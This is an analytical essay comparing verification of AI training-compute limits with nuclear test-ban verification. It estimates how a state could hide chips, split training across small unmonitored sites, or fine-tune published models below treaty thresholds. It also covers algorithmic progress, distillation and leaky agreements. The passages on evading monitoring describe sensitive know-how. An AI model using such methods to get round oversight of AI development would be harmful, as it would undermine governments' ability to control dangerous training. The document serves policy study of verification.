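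A gap that wide leaves both sides uncertain. Shalikashvili thought that such uncertainty would deter a nuclear cheater, and a government that wanted to hide 1,000 chips would face more of it. But its rivals would have just as little reason to be confident that it wasn't hiding them. Scher and colleagues want a search for existing chips because they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

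Seismologists calibrated their estimates with hundreds of known explosions, but nobody has a comparable record for hidden AI clusters. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist yet. Governments could learn more by running trials in which one team sets up a cluster and another looks for it, much as the Nevada experiment of 2026 tested methods for detecting muffled explosions. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and adversarial testing for the verification technology.

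An inventory of chips helps find small clusters only if it is nearly complete. One that covered 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000. If those were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A single cluster of that size would be easy to find by its power use, but the missing chips could instead be split into 200 clusters of 1,000.

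Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, stopping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding chips already outside it. They argue that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the largest permitted run gets smaller. Registering new chips doesn't become impossible at any particular size, and a government can switch off a monitored site as a last resort.

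Their analysis is also partly reassuring. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A cheater couldn't replace its hidden stock, and according to Scher and colleagues, AI chips typically last only a few years. Even so, a thousand H100s working for three years would perform nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4, although the result would come late and on ageing hardware.

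### Training spread over many sites

The estimates so far assume that a cluster is in one place. Developers can also train a model on groups of chips in different locations that exchange results over the internet, though this is less efficient. MIRI's draft treaty already prohibited using such a network for a run above the limit, but each site could be too small to fall under its rule on declaring clusters.

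MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how well secret training spread across many sites would work, extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has yet tried. In response, MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, so a site now needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires the cheater to use five times as many sites.

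A secret network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. MIRI gives no probability but considers it "highly unlikely" that the operation could stay secret, because some of the technicians would report it, inspectors might find a site that led them to others, and most of the world's chips would already be registered.

The argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run, because spreading out the chips makes the buildings and power use less conspicuous but requires more purchases and people. It is less convincing for a run just over 10^24 FLOP, which needs hundreds of chips and therefore far fewer sites and technicians. MIRI considered whether a cheater could secretly train a frontier-scale model, so its conclusion doesn't imply that every prohibited run would be detected.

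### Compute limits and the talks between the United States and China

None of these verification measures is in place, and a treaty would need the support of the two countries that lead in AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that AI treaties would plausibly share several problems with nuclear ones, such as protecting secrets and checking nationwide inventories of items that also have civilian uses. It also suggested that governments would be less willing to accept the burdens of verification, because AI security was still a low priority for them.

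In 2024 American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland to discuss the risks of AI. The Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A limit on training compute could easily raise that suspicion, since it could freeze an American lead. In 1958 Bethe's panel expected a halt to nuclear testing to freeze an American lead too.

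After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying each other about accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, but did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. An incident channel would do little to reveal a secret training run that went as planned.

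In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement. That month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump, by contrast, said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

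## What a hidden AI training run could achieve

Suppose that governments agreed to limit training compute and one of them secretly trained a model on 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The run would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model of September 2025 took roughly that much, an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, used about five times as much compute as V3.2-Exp and scored 21.5. The index is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because it includes kinds of tasks that hardly anyone trained models for at the time.

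DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2-Exp, so a government that had hidden a similar run would have gained little that it couldn't download. Similarly, under the significance argument, a country gains little from secretly testing a crude fission bomb because it can build one without testing. For AI, the argument holds only as long as hidden runs produce nothing better than the models that states can already use, and the same amount of compute can train a more capable model every year.

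### Whether significance has a fixed size

The argument's second premise is that only violations above some size can produce advances that change the strategic balance. Nuclear designers know roughly what that size is from about 2,000 tests. The fusion fuel in a boosted weapon must reach the same temperature whoever builds the weapon, so the yield needed for boosting barely changes.

AI developers have no comparable record. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm itself, could substantially help someone build a model that does, or could do either after modification. A similar definition for nuclear weapons would count any test that taught a designer something useful as significant, perhaps even a hydronuclear test. Barnett uses this broad definition because a model that only speeds up AI research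 may lead to a dangerous successor. He also thinks governments may be unable to tell when development passes the point of no return.

A narrower definition of significance is based on the strategic balance. Barnett's plan would let states keep running their existing models, on the assumption that none of those was catastrophically dangerous. A hidden run would then give a major power an advantage only if it produced something better than the best existing models. Grok 4's training run was about 160 times the size of the thousand-chip run, which looks like a comfortable margin. By comparison, where regional seismic stations are dense, the tests needed for a new strategic weapon are only about seven times as large as those a cautious cheater could hide.

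But the AI margin is misleading, because compute doesn't determine capability even at a single date. Grok 4 passed 65 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025. Less than three months later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed the same score with about 1/130 of the compute. Some of that gap probably reflects wasteful training at xAI, and tests like these miss much of what makes a model useful. Even so, a FLOP limit doesn't correspond to a level of capability in the way that a 1 kt limit roughly corresponds to a class of weapon.

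Barnett gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that governments monitor, and models trained below the limit must be harmless. These are close to the third and second premises of the nuclear argument, respectively. Algorithmic progress weakens both, because it lets a developer build a given model on fewer chips, which are easier to hide, and makes models trained below any fixed limit more capable.

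### How fast the compute requirement falls

The most commonly cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict words in two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objects that without this assumption, progress might have been as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this objection as potentially devastating.

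Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they needed models that differed only in compute. They had 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama models. In these families, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 points a year with compute held fixed. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

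exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends on those 12 models. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. On the same scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. At the central rate, a developer who kept repeating a run of GPT-4's size would reach GPT-5's level in about three and a half years without adding chips.

For each score on the index, MIRI instead found the smallest run that had reached that score by each date between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line through those runs. According to these lines, the smallest run shrank by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, depending on the score. The median factor was 16, and an average weighted toward the scores with better data was about 60.

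A critic of the analysis said that such a wide spread showed the method to be unreliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had distorted the result, because their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author dropped both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that part of his objection. They then each forecast the smallest run that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. The author's forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a yearly factor of 20, and the critic's was about 3 × 10^23, a factor of 13. The forecasts differed by less than a factor of two, although the critic thought that scores overstate progress because later models are better prepared for the tests.

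The table shows how long a cheater would have to wait before a 90-day run could match GPT-4. A hidden run on 1,000 H100s is 6.4 times too small at the start, so if the gap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, the wait is log(6.4) / log(3) ≈ 1.7 years. The last column gives the wait for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Wait with 1,000 H100s | Wait with 16 H100s |
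|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training) | 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (leading models) | 6 | 1–50 | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess (all training) | 10 | 2–50 | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| MIRI's overall expectation (catching up) | 20 | 2–200 | 7 months | 2 years |
| MIRI's highest headline figure (catching up) | 60 | – | 5.5 months | 1.5 years |

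GPT-4 is a convenient yardstick because its compute is roughly known, but matching it would no longer alarm anyone. The table shows how quickly the third premise can stop being true. Under any of these estimates, the smallest run that reaches a given capability shrinks in two years by more than a factor of seven, the 2012 committee's whole nuclear margin. If a government set a limit with a safety factor of ten, that margin would be gone in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in less than seven months at the fastest.

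The agreement between some estimates is also less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them, with halving times of six to eight months, measure unrelated things, one of which is the cost of running models rather than training them.

### Catching up and getting ahead

MIRI's high figures are for catching up to a capability that someone else has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can often read how the leader got there, and can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes distillation as one way Chinese developers have tried to make up for a shortage of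 chips.

Distillation makes it easier to reach the teacher's level, but it can't provide capabilities that no model has yet. Under an agreement that froze the largest training runs, a cheater could therefore approach the best existing models quickly, but would have to rely on its own discoveries to go further. The estimates of 3 to 10 seem a better guide to that later stage than 60, and even they may be too high.

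A major power that secretly caught up with the leaders would restore strategic parity. A smaller state would gain more from the same run, just as a crude bomb matters more to a newcomer's neighbours than to the United States. But models with published weights reduce that gain. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within a few months, so a state that is content with nearly the best may only have to wait for a similar model to be published.

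The violation that needs the least compute is probably continuing to train an existing model. Fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model with extra training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model like DeepSeek-V3, 1 percent is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than a day on 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI's review found that individual improvements to later stages of training were usually worth as much as 5 to 30 times more pre-training.

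MIRI's draft treaty already permits a good deal of further training on older models, up to 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s would pass that limit in about three days, while a legal cluster of 16 would take six months. A cheater who published nothing could start with the strongest published model and improve it for years without satellites detecting the work. This is the closest counterpart to a hydronuclear test, since monitors have almost no chance of detecting it, but the training might be more useful than such a test.

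### The dispute over compute thresholds

Governments already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds, mainly as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. They also discuss how to update a threshold and whether to replace it with "effective compute", which counts a run as larger if its methods are more efficient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which defends regulating AI through chips, concedes that better hardware and software will erode many such measures.

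Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a related criticism of the EU's threshold, which relies on the idea that ever larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities.

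One reason to doubt that idea is that a model can perform better if it uses more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Governments could try to count this compute too, but the threshold would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The gains are also limited, because a model of GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times as much compute per answer unless researchers spent a long time working out how to use it well.

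Much of this dispute is about domestic regulation, where an outdated threshold causes a manageable problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the EU may inspect many models that no longer need it. Regulators can add other tests, since they use the threshold only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler's defence seems sound for that purpose.

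A treaty limit has to do more than a filter, because a run below the limit isn't a violation. If a dangerous model becomes possible at 10^23 FLOP, a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 permits it, and governments would have to renegotiate while the model's developers pointed out that they had obeyed the rules. Hooker's criticism is therefore more damaging to a treaty than to a filter. But it shows only that a limit needs a set date for being lowered, which a test ban never needed, and not that a limit is useless.

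### Many runs for the risk of one

The fourth premise is that developing a weapon takes several tests, so the chance of discovery grows with each one. This depends on each test producing its own signal, but the signs of an undeclared AI cluster, such as its power draw, hardly change with the number of training runs.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose one cheater has a 90 percent chance of hiding each nuclear test, and another has a 90 percent chance of hiding a cluster for a year. The first has a 43 percent chance of hiding eight tests (0.9^8). The second can complete eight 90-day training runs in two years, with an 81 percent chance of keeping the cluster hidden (0.9^2). The cluster could also run hundreds of small experiments at no extra risk.

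The premise does hold for a cheater who misuses declared chips. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching each large enough violation, so the chance of getting away with three such violations would be one in a thousand. This gives the cheater a reason to keep undeclared chips, for which the premise fails.

A training run produces a model that is ready to use. After a nuclear test, the tester has measurements but still has to manufacture and deploy warheads, which takes time and leaves traces. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest published models take up about 1 terabyte and would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

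Discovering a hidden training run after it has finished achieves less than discovering a nuclear programme after the event. Inspectors could seize the cluster, and the state could promise to delete the model, but Barnett thinks nobody could verify that it had destroyed every copy. The 2012 committee worried about countries that need only one nuclear test. One successful training run always gives a state the model, though the state may need more runs to develop the next one.

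Developers need many runs to get to a successful one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A cheater with 1,000 chips could test about four ideas a year at full size if it did nothing else. Repeated runs would therefore slow the cheater down, and the extra time would make a leak more likely.

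### What states that obeyed could do in reply

The fifth premise contains two claims. The first is that a cheater could get the same benefits without cheating. This is true as long as published models are as good as what a hidden run can produce, but it would become less true every year under an agreement that stopped other developers from releasing better models.

The second claim is that other states could counter a cheater's gains without breaking the limit themselves. The 2012 committee could make this claim about nuclear weapons because the United States already had tested designs of equal or greater capability. States that obeyed a compute limit would likewise have the best models from before it, and nearly all of the world's 20 million AI chips to run them on. They could let those models spend far more compute on each answer. This loophole in compute thresholds would help them more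 than the cheater because they have many more chips. The strategy would work until extra compute stopped improving the old models' answers.

The natural reply to a better hidden model would be to train a better one openly. The 2012 committee's standard for military significance was whether the United States would have to resume testing, and by that standard the hidden model would be significant. The nuclear argument fails most clearly for AI here, because an old model can't be relied on to match a new one, whereas an untested warhead design can match a rival's new warhead.

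States could at least respond quickly to a hidden run. American policy in 2012 was to be able to resume nuclear testing within two to three years. A state with a declared data centre of 100,000 H100s could repeat a run that had taken a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips three months in about 22 hours, if the work divided up perfectly. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take nine days. The state would have enough chips, but it would also need the cheater's methods, which it might not have if the agreement had also restricted research. It could try to steal the methods or the model itself, since a spy could copy a terabyte as easily as its owner could.

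How long other states have to respond depends on when they discover the hidden model, and its existence alone would not alert them. A delay in discovery would do the most harm if the model could do AI research. Barnett argues that such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress simply by running, without any large training run. The Epoch AI author thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold back this feedback loop, but he gives about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI research is automated. At that speed, software progress would make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in compute in about five months. Governments would then have very little time to meet Nitze's standard, though they would have years in the more likely case that a shortage of compute slows progress.

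### What a small cluster can't do

A hidden run is less alarming than the estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, partly because a state needs chips to use a model as well as to train it. A thousand H100s have enough memory for about 77 copies of a one-terabyte model. That might be plenty for designing a weapon or breaking into a few well-defended networks, but it wouldn't be enough to run much of an economy or replace a large company's researchers. A shortage of compute also makes it harder to serve many users, run experiments and train bigger models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Compute limits distillation too. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports Anthropic's finding that copying a rival's model at scale through its public service still takes substantial compute.

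Research may also outgrow a small cluster. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the hardware used in the original experiments for 36 algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s would have been enough for half of them, so he concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the hardware used to develop new improvements was doubling each year. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

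That would put typical research at the edge of what a cheater could hide. The figures leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than the figures show. But researchers short of chips would presumably learn to manage with fewer, as DeepSeek did. The study can't distinguish experiments that needed a large cluster from those that used one only because it was available.

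One counter-argument is that much algorithmic progress may be a by-product of growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had measured. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, and the wider literature suggested that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

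The missing gains seemed to come from innovations that help large runs more than small ones. The main example is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In the researchers' experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 8 to 29 as they raised the performance target, and they estimated it would have been about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. They attributed 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

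Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for a limit on training runs. On Gundlach and colleagues' projections, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 because compute was also growing, and would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then double every 13 months instead of every 7, or grow about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the thousand-chip cluster would need 2.9 years instead of 1.7 to match GPT-4. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, a one-time invention, so progress at a fixed size might be slower still. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on run size would work better than people had thought, and that this weakens the case for also restricting research.

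This is good news for an agreement, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's proposed limit, and the projections extrapolate from them by five orders of magnitude. A hidden run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be larger than any run in the projections, so it would already benefit from the transformer and any other advance that needs scale. The cheater would lose only the further gains from a larger run.

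Better training data is another source of progress, and it may not need scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's total compute froze. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. So a frozen frontier would probably slow algorithmic progress, perhaps by half, but not stop it. Barnett still argues in a 2026 paper that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He thinks governments would be helped by the small number of people who can advance the frontier, since a state that recruited many of them into a secret programme might attract attention.

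### A leaky agreement or none

The 2002 committee judged secret nuclear tests by how much of a treaty's benefit they would remove, rather than by whether they were possible. Secret AI training runs can be judged the same way. Without an agreement, the largest runs would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. After three more years at that pace, the largest runs would use 69 times as much compute, while a hidden cluster that could not buy chips would stay the same size. Algorithmic progress doesn't affect this comparison, since it would help both.

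To illustrate the delay, suppose that models become dangerous at 100 times the effective compute of the largest runs on the day of signing, and that a cheater can hide a cluster with a hundredth of the compute of those runs. The table gives the time until someone reaches the danger point. The last column assumes that the cheater immediately catches up with the leaders by copying, as DeepSeek nearly did with Grok 4, and then has to make the remaining progress alone.

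| Yearly algorithmic progress | No agreement | Leaky agreement | Leaky agreement, instant catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 years | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

Even in the last column, the agreement roughly doubles the time available. The longer delays are probably underestimates, since a frozen frontier would slow algorithmic progress and hidden chips would wear out after a few years. If progress were as fast as MIRI's highest figure, the agreement would delay the danger point by only about 17 months, or by three to four months if the cheater caught up at once. A government that could hide 10,000 chips would reach the danger point about two years sooner if progress were a factor of 3 per year.

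A leaky agreement therefore looks much better than none if the danger is the model itself, as MIRI believes. It is less clearly better if the danger is a rival's advantage. Without an agreement, several states would reach each new capability within months of each other, so none would have it alone for long. Under a leaky agreement, a cheater that got past the frozen frontier would have its new capabilities to itself until the others noticed. The 2002 committee could largely ignore this problem because it judged that hidden tests would never take Russia or China past what the United States already had. A similar judgement about AI would hold only for a time, and governments would have to decide in advance whether to lower the limit before it stopped being true.
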